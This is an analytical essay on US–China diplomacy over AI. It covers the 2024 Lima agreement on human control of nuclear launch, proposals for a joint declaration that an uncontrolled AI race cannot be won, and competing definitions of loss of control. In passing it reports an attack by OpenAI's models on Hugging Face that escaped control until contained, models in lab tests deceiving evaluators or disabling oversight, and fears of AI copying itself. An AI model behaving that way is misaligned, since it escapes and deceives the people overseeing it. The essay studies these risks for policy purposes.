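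It is uncertain whether China rejected human control of nuclear launch in Geneva. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that it had, citing remarks by Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who had helped lead the American delegation. But Chhabra's quoted remarks only restate the American position and say that every country should sign up to it, and the claim that Beijing refused is the newspaper's paraphrase. The Reuters reporters Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) wrote in November, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, that the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. It is safer to say that China had not yet agreed.

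### China and the Seoul blueprint

In September 2024, China declined to publicly endorse a similar commitment. Nearly 100 countries, including China, attended a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. About 60 adopted the summit's "Blueprint for Action", according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China did not, although the blueprint was not legally binding (Fortune, 2024).

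Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence, which looks like a reversal. When a reporter at the briefing after the meeting asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed, he declined to speak for the Chinese. He said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

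China's position may have changed less between Seoul and Lima than it seemed, because the text Xi accepted in Lima was considerably narrower than the one his officials had turned down in Seoul. The Seoul blueprint used the 2022 Western wording, which called for human control over everything critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. News reports often replaced those words with an ellipsis, which made the two texts look almost the same.

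China may also have objected to the forum, as it has been more willing to discuss military AI at the United Nations. According to SIPRI (2026), China advocated human control of "relevant weapon systems" there in 2021. Its UN ambassador made the same general point in March 2024. By November, China had accepted the principle for weapons in general but had avoided applying it by name to nuclear weapons in an agreement with the United States.

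### Why so obvious a sentence took so long

Sullivan admits that the sentence sounds like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since hardly anyone would argue for giving AI control of nuclear weapons. But he says it took more than a year to negotiate, because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. If China agreed to it with the United States, it would be seen to differ from Russia.

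This account comes from one side, and from the official whose achievement it was, but other evidence fits it. In November 2023, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid clashes in space. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, report that by May 2024 China had given no substantive reply and had declined another meeting. China was resisting most US nuclear proposals, including ones unrelated to AI.

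Before the Geneva talks, Jeremy Chan of the consultancy Eurasia Group and a colleague judged in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* that China already agreed with the norm. Chan thought China might be reluctant to say so while the United States refused to reduce its stockpile or match China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

If these explanations are right, the two governments were slow to agree mainly because the sentence was about nuclear weapons, which they were already in dispute over, more than because it was about AI.

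Asked at the briefing how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not believe there was "an imminent risk" of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term risk that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds" on practically anything in either field. He said it was necessary to "start somewhere", with basic principles.

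### How good a precedent is it?

Those who value the agreement mostly do so because China had never made this statement before, as an NHPR report, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), noted. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) called it a "big victory" for Biden after months of reported resistance. Camp and Bachman consider it the most significant result of the US–China talks on AI. They take it as a sign that China may be prepared to rule out some military uses of AI, and they suggest using it as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI.

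For anyone hoping for a declaration about an AI race, the Lima meeting shows that the two presidents can state a shared limit on AI in the same words, even while their governments are fighting over technology. It was reasonable to doubt this before the meeting.

The sceptical case is that the limit was too easy to accept. Paul Scharre, an American specialist in military AI, had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" six months earlier, in an interview for Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. The two governments also agreed on no way of checking compliance, and it is hard to see how an outsider could confirm whether a person or a machine makes launch decisions inside another country's command system. Kimball calls the general principle of keeping a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient", because governments have not agreed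 on definitions and nobody is answerable for breaking it. That criticism seems about right, since the agreement rules out something real but nothing that either government is known to have wanted.

The agreement also does not mention a race. At the same meeting, Xi complained about American limits on advanced chip exports, and Sullivan told reporters that Biden had defended them.

According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Biden in Lima that a new Cold War "should not be fought and cannot be won", words very like the 1985 formula about nuclear war. The White House left that remark out of its readout. So the wording is clearly acceptable to Beijing, at least for a rivalry it accuses Washington of pursuing.

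The long negotiation suggests that a no-winner declaration would be harder to get, since it would concern a competition that both governments are engaged in. It might instead be easier, because a text confined to AI could avoid the disputes over no-first-use and arsenal size that apparently held up the Lima sentence, and Russia would have less reason to object. But it would also raise the issues of chips and export controls, which had already taken up part of the Geneva meeting.

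### Follow-up

The agreement did not lead to a series of talks. At the briefing in Lima, Sullivan said that Donald Trump's incoming team had given him no assurances that it would carry the agreement forward. By April 2025, according to Camp and Bachman, the new administration had not indicated whether it would continue the AI dialogue with China.

Both governments have kept the principle in their national policies. The Arms Control Association quotes an American report from May 2026 in which the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This continues the wording Washington used in 2022. In its arms-control white paper of November 2025, China called for humans to bear "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control, which is close to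 what Chinese diplomats were saying before Lima. Neither passage mentions the agreement. Each government has returned to its own wording, and the American wording is still broader.

Other nuclear powers have made similar statements. Russia told the 2026 treaty review conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, and India said the same year that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. These statements are consistent with a spreading norm, but there is little evidence that the Lima agreement prompted them.

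In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. Kimball urged Trump and Xi to start such talks at their Washington summit that September. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described two months later is broader than the Lima agreement, but neither government has published a text that connects the two.

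## Who has proposed a joint declaration on uncontrolled AI?

Most of the people who have asked the American and Chinese leaders to act together on uncontrolled AI are outside government, including former officials, think tanks, columnists and scientists. One US senator has also done so. Some cite Reagan and Gorbachev and others argue that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, but few do both. Those whose own wording comes closest to Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 sentence have generally asked for something other than a similar joint declaration, such as a milder statement, further talks or a treaty.

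### The closest echoes of 1985

Mark Beall's wording comes closest. He was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In June, Beall (2025) told a House committee on China that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived". The first half resembles Reagan and Gorbachev's Geneva statement, but they were describing something that must never happen, while Beall spoke as if the race had already begun and had to be survived. He drew a comparison with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

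Beall's reason was that a superintelligence without guardrails could destroy electrical grids or develop incurable viruses, whichever country built it. He said the United States might need a treaty and should be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing, with any deal depending on verification, but he did not ask for a joint declaration. He also wanted the United States to dominate the separate commercial and military race through deregulation and faster deployment.

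Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme technological risks, had made a similar argument nine months earlier. In a widely read essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had urged the United States to beat China to AGI. Brakel (2024) replied in *Panda vs. Eagle* that such a race "only makes sense if this is a race that can actually be won". He quoted Aschenbrenner's admission that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people.

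Brakel's second argument is that even if the United States could control the AI it built, China or Russia might attack first to avoid permanent subjugation. He wanted Western governments to take the modest step of keeping China involved in two upcoming meetings, a gathering of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and a summit in Paris.

The writers who do cite Reagan and Gorbachev draw other lessons from them. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) quote Reagan's line about nuclear war to summarize mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return, and then call for a summit. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the arms agreement Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated, and wants a treaty. An essay in The Cipher Brief after the May 2026 summit in Beijing recalls Reagan and Gorbachev's despondent faces after a failed negotiation and expresses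 hope that Trump and Xi will reach a working arrangement on AI.

None of these people, including Beall and Kissinger, asked Trump and Xi to repeat the 1985 sentence with an AI race in place of nuclear war. Someone else may well have done so, since the parallel is easy to see.

Beijing may also resist the Cold War model. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Townhall, Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Xi used the 1985 formula himself in Lima, so Beijing probably doesn't object to the wording, but it might object to being cast as the Soviet Union.

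### A statement from the two presidents

In the same article, Beall said he wanted Trump and Xi to leave Beijing with "a single sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk", and each side to name an official with the power to build on it. The proposed sentence was milder than his own line of the year before.

Beall calls his approach a competition floor. Above the floor, the United States would tighten export controls and compete without restraint on chips, models and standards. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on runaway AI and the use of AI as a weapon. He argues that an AI threat from a Chinese company endangers Beijing, just as one from an American company endangers Washington, so the two governments need not trust each other to cooperate. He does not explain why he dropped the stronger claim, though the milder one would be easier for Trump to sign.

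The most detailed proposal for a presidential statement comes from a September 2026 report by the Center for American Progress. The Center's main argument is that work on controlling AI needs time more than it needs chips, energy or money, and that competition leaves very little time. It argues that the two governments could create more time by pacing, which means deliberately moderating the speed of frontier development.

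The think tank had some support from inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts at pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter did not specify how pacing would work.

Like Beall, the think tank argues that self-interest is enough. The Chinese Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and a rogue system that caused chaos across the country would threaten that. The think tank suggests that the party is confident it can manage its own laboratories and worries more about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is a guess, though a reasonable one.

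The report advised American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on that summer's attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to take questions. They should then ask outright whether China was willing to develop ways of pacing. If it was, the two sides could aim for five results:

1. **An "AI red phone".** The two governments would use this channel to share urgent safety concerns in real time. The report concedes that such lines between Washington and Beijing have a mixed history.
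2. **A definition of a "genuine security threat".** It would identify the dangers from frontier AI that require pacing, as opposed to ordinary commercial competition. It would start narrow and could widen later.
3. **A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.** Officials, scientists, companies and safety groups could take part. They would explore a Chinese suggestion of joint testing and possible regulation of dangerous capabilities.
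4. **A joint declaration on research.** Both countries would declare that the latest work on alignment and control is a public good, and commit to publishing it.
5. **A joint statement by Trump and Xi.** The presidents would affirm their concern about misalignment and loss of control, and commit to a dialogue on possible efforts at pacing.

The presidents' statement comes last mainly because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead ministerial talks before Trump and Xi met later in the month. This order would also give ministers a chance to settle which threat they meant before the presidents expressed concern about it. The statement would "send an official message of concern" to people outside the talks. The report argues that important groups may ignore pacing until at least one of the two governments treats it as a possibility.

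The fourth item is also a declaration, and arguably a bolder one, because it calls for both countries to act. According to the report, a better alignment technique gives nobody a lasting advantage, and a country that keeps such a technique secret only makes it more likely that somebody else will build a system nobody can control.

The report gives a reason to publish American findings even if China does not publish its own: Chinese developers could use them to make their freely downloadable models safer. The offer covers only alignment and control, because the think tank accuses China of taking foreign companies' intellectual property.

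Neither text would include the no-winner claim. In the event, the September summit produced only separate readouts on AI.

Three weeks before the summit, Quan Zhao argued in The Jakarta Post that before negotiating anything, the leaders should change their assumption that AI is a tool and will stay under control. He thought the planned agenda took this for granted, which let the leaders argue about who gains an edge and who gets access, but not ask what happens if AI becomes more than a tool.

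Zhao also argues against waiting for proof, because by the time anyone had it, finance, defence and health care would depend so heavily on AI that switching it off would itself be a catastrophe. The claim that nobody can win the race requires the same change of assumption, since a government that expects to control whatever it builds has little reason to accept that it cannot win.

### A summit and shared guidelines

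Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Allison, a Harvard political scientist, proposed that the two presidents talk privately and face to face about "AI arms control." Each president would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks. In the longer run, governments would negotiate an international framework and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

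Their main reason was that only two countries could then train the most advanced models, which gave those countries a narrow window to set guidelines together. They learned from the Cold War that rivals can discover "islands of shared interests" even while racing. They also thought AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. That favours something quick, such as an agreed statement, over a treaty. However, they did not propose a sentence for the leaders to issue.

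Their case does not include the claim that nobody can win. Rendall and colleagues quote Allison elsewhere as saying that the United States "can compete—and win" against China in AI, so a person can evidently believe in winning and still want the two presidents to agree on guardrails.

Sullivan took a similar position in January 2026, and treated the Lima sentence on nuclear launch as a beginning.

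In August 2026 Thomas Greminger, who heads the GCSP, supported a proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. States would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and joint responses, within a framework much lighter than a treaty. Because the compact would be open to all states, the US and Chinese presidents would not appear to be making concessions to each other, but it would lack the force of a statement by the two rivals alone.

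Chinese institutions have also called for cooperation. Tsinghua CISS objects that talk of winning the race now dominates American policy debates, and argues that no country can manage some of the most serious risks alone. The state-run magazine Beijing Review (2026) published an opinion piece suggesting joint approaches to classifying risks, assessing safety and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

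The Beijing Review piece lists false answers from chatbots, data breaches, biased algorithms and malicious use as challenges, but not loss of control. An American and a Chinese official could both endorse a sentence about shared AI risk while thinking of different risks.

### A deal or a treaty at once

Other writers would pursue a deal without a joint declaration. In RealClearWire in July 2025, Jason Hausenloy proposed what he called a grand AI deal, limited to superintelligence. To show that the danger was not a fringe worry, he cited Elon Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems smarter than humans will kill everyone. Alongside the deal, the United States would protect its data and trade secrets and bring chip production home.

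*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that Trump and Xi sign a treaty banning the development of unsafe AI. Its restrictions would apply only when AI is close to becoming dangerous. This follows the model of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a certain step if a certain danger appears.

Besides addressing loss of control, the treaty is also meant to reduce the risk of war. Even if AGI stayed under human control, each country might sabotage the other's projects for fear of being dominated, and the sabotage could escalate into war. The condition makes the treaty easier to accept, because neither government gives up anything at first. But they would still have to agree on what counts as too close, a problem much like defining a "genuine security threat".

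The Washington Examiner article, published before Xi's September 2026 visit, appeals to Trump's reputation as a dealmaker. It calls for a "strong international agreement" to end reckless competition, which it says raises the chances that people lose control of AI. In both the article and the no-winner claim, the competition itself is the danger, but the article does not say that nobody could win.

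Sanders made the most far-reaching proposal. On 13 September 2026 he called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. He argued that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated an arms agreement to prevent nuclear war, and that Trump and Xi must do the same to stop AI from acting independently of human control. He used that agreement as his precedent, not the two leaders' statement that a nuclear war cannot be won.

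In the same article, Chang Jun Yan of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told the BBC that a deal would be "next to impossible", because AI is among each state's core security interests. Kissinger and Allison had made a similar objection to earlier calls for a pause, writing that no great power had ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

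Supporters of a treaty need the no-winner claim to answer this objection. If a superintelligence would not serve the country that built it, giving it up is not the sacrifice Kissinger and Allison had in mind. Governments that reject the claim would see a ban as a surrender and have strong reasons to cheat. So a declaration might have to come first, to test whether the two leaders accept the reason for a treaty.

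Rendall and his co-authors are cautious about treaties because they doubt that states would accept the monitoring that restrictions require. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a ban might only delay it.

### Drafts by scientists

Scientists from China and Western countries have already agreed on texts that governments could borrow. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) describes two from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. The Ditchley Statement called for coordinated global action on AI risks. The Beijing Statement, which followed in March 2024, set out "red lines" that AI should not cross, including autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human approval) and deceiving regulators.

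The scientists also suggested that governments define red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They cited the scientific and governmental coordination during the Cold War that "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The signatories include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal.

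Some of the Chinese scientists who share these concerns have official standing. In June 2024, according to Brakel, Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the leaders of China's AI safety institute. Zeng and Xue joined Sanders for a panel in April 2026, where Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, collected only encouraging statements for the memo. The memo shows that these ideas are respectable in China, but it is little evidence of what Xi would sign.

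The red lines are more precise than anything in the proposed presidential statements, which makes them harder to adopt. Beall notes that American laboratories already publish tests in which their own models try to deceive evaluators or disable oversight. If the two governments declared that deception requires termination, they would immediately have to decide which existing models to shut down.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Zeng signed it, along with many leading Western researchers. It is nearly as short as the 1985 sentence and would be easy for two presidents to copy, but it is about a shared danger and does not mention a race.

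### Safety in parallel

Other specialists think joint texts are the wrong aim. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), calls a grand bargain that would broadly ease AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". He also rejects any deal in which the United States would relax chip export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. His alternative is AI safety in parallel, in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two share what they learn without bargaining over it.

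In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe how technical experts and senior officials might use such an exchange to compare best practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems. The participants would not negotiate, and they would not discuss export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models.

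Sharing AI safety research has a good Cold War precedent. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and his co-authors argue that no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away solutions to the alignment problem. They add that joint safety research might succeed even if every other initiative fails. They allow that one country could win the AI race but warn that all humanity could lose it. They favour research as the remedy and do not propose a declaration.

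The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* presents a harder version of the rival view. It argues that Beijing sees AI dialogues as a chance to obtain technology it needs to catch up, so Washington should limit any regular dialogue to safety and combine it with "maximum pressure", including tighter export controls and as large an American lead as possible.

The reply is that most of these objections concern bargains, and a declaration need not be one. The two countries could acknowledge that both could lose control of AI without transferring chips or relaxing export controls. Beall would tighten export controls and still have the presidents issue such a statement. The Center for American Progress would use a joint declaration to back the research sharing that supporters of the parallel approach want.

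Parallel work also doesn't address what each government believes about the other. A laboratory or ministry that expects its rival to race has a reason to cut corners, even if it has read all the rival's safety research. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government's authority. Maximum pressure would do roughly the opposite. A joint statement might provide some reassurance if the two governments believed each other.

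The two approaches are compatible, and the parallel one has the practical advantage that engineers can start exchanging methods before anyone has agreed on what to call the danger. The arguments against a grand bargain are strong, but they are much weaker against a one-sentence declaration.

### The proposals compared

People who argue that nobody can win an uncontrolled AI race have mostly addressed Americans. Statements drafted for the US and Chinese presidents to make or sign have mostly covered only the shared danger. The main exception is the September 2026 editorial in The Standard, which addressed both leaders.

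| Who and when | Wording or request | Addressed to | Which statement it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | A summit, guidelines and a scientists' advisory group | Biden and Xi | Shared danger |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–24 | Red lines that "mandate immediate termination" | Governments | Human control and shared danger |
| Brakel, September 2024 | Racing makes sense only if someone can win | American policymakers | No winner |
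| Beall, June 2025 | The race "cannot be won – only survived" | US Congress | No winner |
| Hausenloy in RealClearWire, July 2025 | A deal limited to superintelligence | American readers | No winner |
| *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, Trump's second term | A treaty against unsafe AI that takes effect near the danger point | Trump and Xi | Shared danger |
| Beall in Townhall, May 2026 | One sentence "acknowledging shared AI risk" | Trump and Xi | Shared danger |
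| Washington Examiner, 2026 | A "strong international agreement" to end reckless competition | Trump | Shared danger |
| Greminger of the GCSP, August 2026 | A global compact with minimum safeguards | All states | Shared danger |
| Center for American Progress, September 2026 | A statement of concern about loss of control, and talks on pacing | Trump and Xi | Shared danger |
| Sanders in Common Dreams, September 2026 | A treaty with a pause and a ban on superintelligence | Trump | Human control |
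| The Standard, September 2026 | The race is "a zero-sum illusion"; a binding accord | Trump and Xi | Close to no winner |
| Rendall and colleagues, October 2026 | Shared research on AI safety | US government | Shared danger |

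## What would a declaration commit the two governments to?

The text below is only an illustration. It pairs the claim that an uncontrolled AI race cannot be won with the commitments its supporters would probably want to add.

The declaration would state that an uncontrolled AI race cannot be won and that advanced AI must stay under human control. Each government would commit not to seek advantage over the other through AI systems that it cannot control. The two governments would also commit to hold talks on how to tell whether a system is under control.

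| Clause | What would fulfil it | What would breach it | Who could see a breach | What a government could go on doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No winner | Believing it | Nothing; a leader could contradict it but not break it | Anyone could notice a contradiction | Everything, including racing |
| 2. Human control | Keeping people able to direct, correct and stop every advanced system | Running a system that nobody can stop, or letting a company do so | The developer, and outsiders if the system does damage elsewhere | Building more capable AI at full speed, if it expects to keep control |
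| 3. No advantage from uncontrolled systems | Holding back a useful system until its makers can control it | Using or funding a system to get ahead, knowing that nobody controls it | Mostly officials and engineers on the inside | Export controls, subsidies, military AI and any race in controllable systems |
| 4. Talks | Meeting and discussing tests | Refusing to meet | Both governments at once, and soon the press | Everything else, including talking without result |

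### What each clause asks for

Clause 1 is a claim about how a race would turn out and commits neither government to any action. A president could sign it and approve a larger AI budget the same day without breaking a promise, though critics would call him insincere. Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and also that it "must never be fought". Adding "and must never be run" to Clause 1 would create a promise of sorts, but each government would still decide for itself whether its race was uncontrolled.

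Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has already come fairly close to the belief that an uncontrolled AI race cannot be won. At the 2025 World Economic Forum, according to MIRI, he warned that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

Clause 2 leaves open who must keep AI under control and which AI counts as advanced, though it sounds stricter. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent has described the military understanding in both wide and narrow terms. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an interview in which he said that humans should be involved in "any military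 decisions" AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An army that let drones pick their own targets would breach the wider wording but comply with the narrower one, because choosing a target is a military decision but hardly a major operation.

A government could also breach clause 2 by accident, because a model could escape human control even at a careful laboratory.

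Clause 3 is the nearest counterpart to the 1985 pledge not to seek military superiority, because it concerns what the two countries build in order to get ahead. It is much narrower, since it rules out only an advantage that comes from systems nobody controls, whereas the 1985 pledge ruled out seeking superiority of any kind. Clause 3 would still allow ordinary rivalry, including two steps the US took in the days before the Shenzhen summit. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The State Department announced a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

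Clause 3 is weak because a breach depends on what a government knows. A government that wrongly believes its laboratories have a system under control is keeping its promise, even though its mistake can lead to a disaster. Worse, the clause discourages testing, since an agency that never tests a model will never learn that nobody can control it.

The declaration could fix this by reversing the burden of proof, so that neither government may seek advantage through an AI system until it has shown that it can control that system, but this would be a far larger commitment. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment writes that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to ensure that AI stays safe as it grows more powerful. If he is right, nobody could currently prove control over the most advanced systems, and the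 stricter clause would nearly halt work on them.

Clause 4 would commit the two governments to the least, and it is the only clause whose breach both would be sure to notice. They would also have plenty to discuss. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocal exchanges on safety incidents, model evaluation methods and red-teaming, according to a summary of her remarks in the newsletter aisafetychina. Bessent said before Shenzhen that the two sides would use the talks there to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA.

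A delegation could attend such talks and offer nothing, but Sheehan thinks the other side would usually notice. American officials could not take a Chinese assurance about testing on trust, but he argues that a detailed conversation often makes it "abundantly clear" whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Governments would also have a legitimate reason to withhold some information, because the methods for testing whether a model can design a new pathogen are close to the methods for building a model that can.

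### Would the text be legally binding?

Whether a text is a treaty depends mainly on what the governments agree in it, not on its title. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though Washington accepts much of its content as customary law.

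The International Court of Justice has had to decide whether some borderline documents were legally binding. In 1978 it considered whether a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers obliged their countries to bring a dispute before it. The court held that a communiqué can be a binding agreement, but concluded from the wording and circumstances that this one was not. In 1994 it ruled that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar were binding. Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement, but the court rejected this argument because the minutes listed commitments.

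Lawyers who want to keep a text from being legally binding choose its verbs carefully. Binding texts usually say that the parties "shall" do things, and include provisions on entry into force and withdrawal. Non-binding texts tend to say that the participants "will" or "intend to" do them. The illustrative declaration has no provisions on entry into force, and a court could measure compliance with hardly any of it. A court would very probably treat it as non-binding, and one line saying so in the text would remove the doubt.

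The declaration would be a political commitment. If one government broke it, the other could not sue, but it could protest, impose lawful penalties such as new trade restrictions, or stop honoring its own commitments.

American law requires the executive branch to tell Congress about some international declarations even when they are not legally binding. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally covered only binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties. In December 2022, Congress extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments", with effect from September 2023. An instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee asks about it in writing. The State Department must send the text to Congress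 in a monthly report and, with exceptions for matters such as classified material, publish it within 120 days.

A joint declaration with China on an AI race would almost certainly meet the test of significance. But the State Department makes the initial judgement, and the act excludes non-binding instruments concluded under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exception could matter for an understanding about military AI. The act also requires only that Congress be informed, not that it vote on the declaration.

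The legal form matters most when leaders change. A treaty binds the state, so a new president needs legal grounds to leave it, usually a withdrawal clause. A political commitment can be dropped with an announcement, as Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the Obama administration had treated as a set of political commitments. Trump's current term ends in January 2029, while China has no presidential term limit, so the United States would probably be the first to reconsider an AI declaration. Congress could make the substance more durable by writing it into a statute, for instance as a safety requirement for American developers.

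### What does "uncontrolled" mean?

All four clauses depend on what "control" means, and the two governments have not agreed on a test for it. According to the Center for American Progress, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that the Chinese have many different definitions of "loss of control".

The related word "controllable" has an even longer history in Chinese policy. According to Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), officials in the 2010s used it for a vague idea of state control over the whole chain of AI technology. Explicit concern about humans losing control of AI appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also use the word for industrial control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the word also covers cybersecurity and a preference for domestic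 technology.

Control can also mean control of information. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released standards in the name of AI safety, and China Media Project (2025) argues that they write the party's existing controls on information into AI rules. On that understanding, a chatbot that criticises the party is unsafe even though engineers can switch it off. Sheehan warns similarly about the "emergency response systems" that Xi called for in July 2026. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content.

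Beijing's concern about losing control of AI extends beyond censorship. In a September 2024 safety framework, China said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* reports that the 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In the third edition, from September 2026, China warned of a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). American researchers have very similar worries. A declaration that referred only to "loss of control" would cover both this danger and the concern about censoring chatbots.

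The most careful Chinese attempt to define loss of control for AI comes from Li Qiang, a specialist in military law. In his entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), he acknowledges that Chinese literature has no established definition. He proposes that loss of control occurs when a system does not operate according to the objectives humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene.

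The part about oversight would work well in a declaration. The part about objectives is too broad, because a translation program that mistranslates a menu also fails to do what its makers intended. Li also counts terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a form of lost control, though the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks. In an interview in the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University treats malicious use and loss of control as separate categories, and calls loss of control the most concerning.

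Li then suggests applying two tests from international law to AI systems. Courts use these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for the conduct of an armed group, and Li would put an AI system in the group's place. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts.

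The two tests of control could give different results for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained the models and set their task, so it arguably had overall control. It did not order the attack, so it lacked effective control of it. But both tests were designed to establish who is responsible for an act, whereas the no-winner claim depends on whether anyone could have stopped it, and a company can be fully responsible for a system that has escaped its control.

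Whether the same episode counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, called it the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. It plainly qualifies under Li's definition. If loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, it was at most a temporary case, since OpenAI later contained the models. The two governments could therefore sign clause 2 and then disagree about whether the best-known incident of the year breached it.

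A definition that applies only after a system behaves badly has the opposite problem of being too narrow. It would miss a system that behaved well but that nobody could stop, and the no-winner claim is mainly about such systems.

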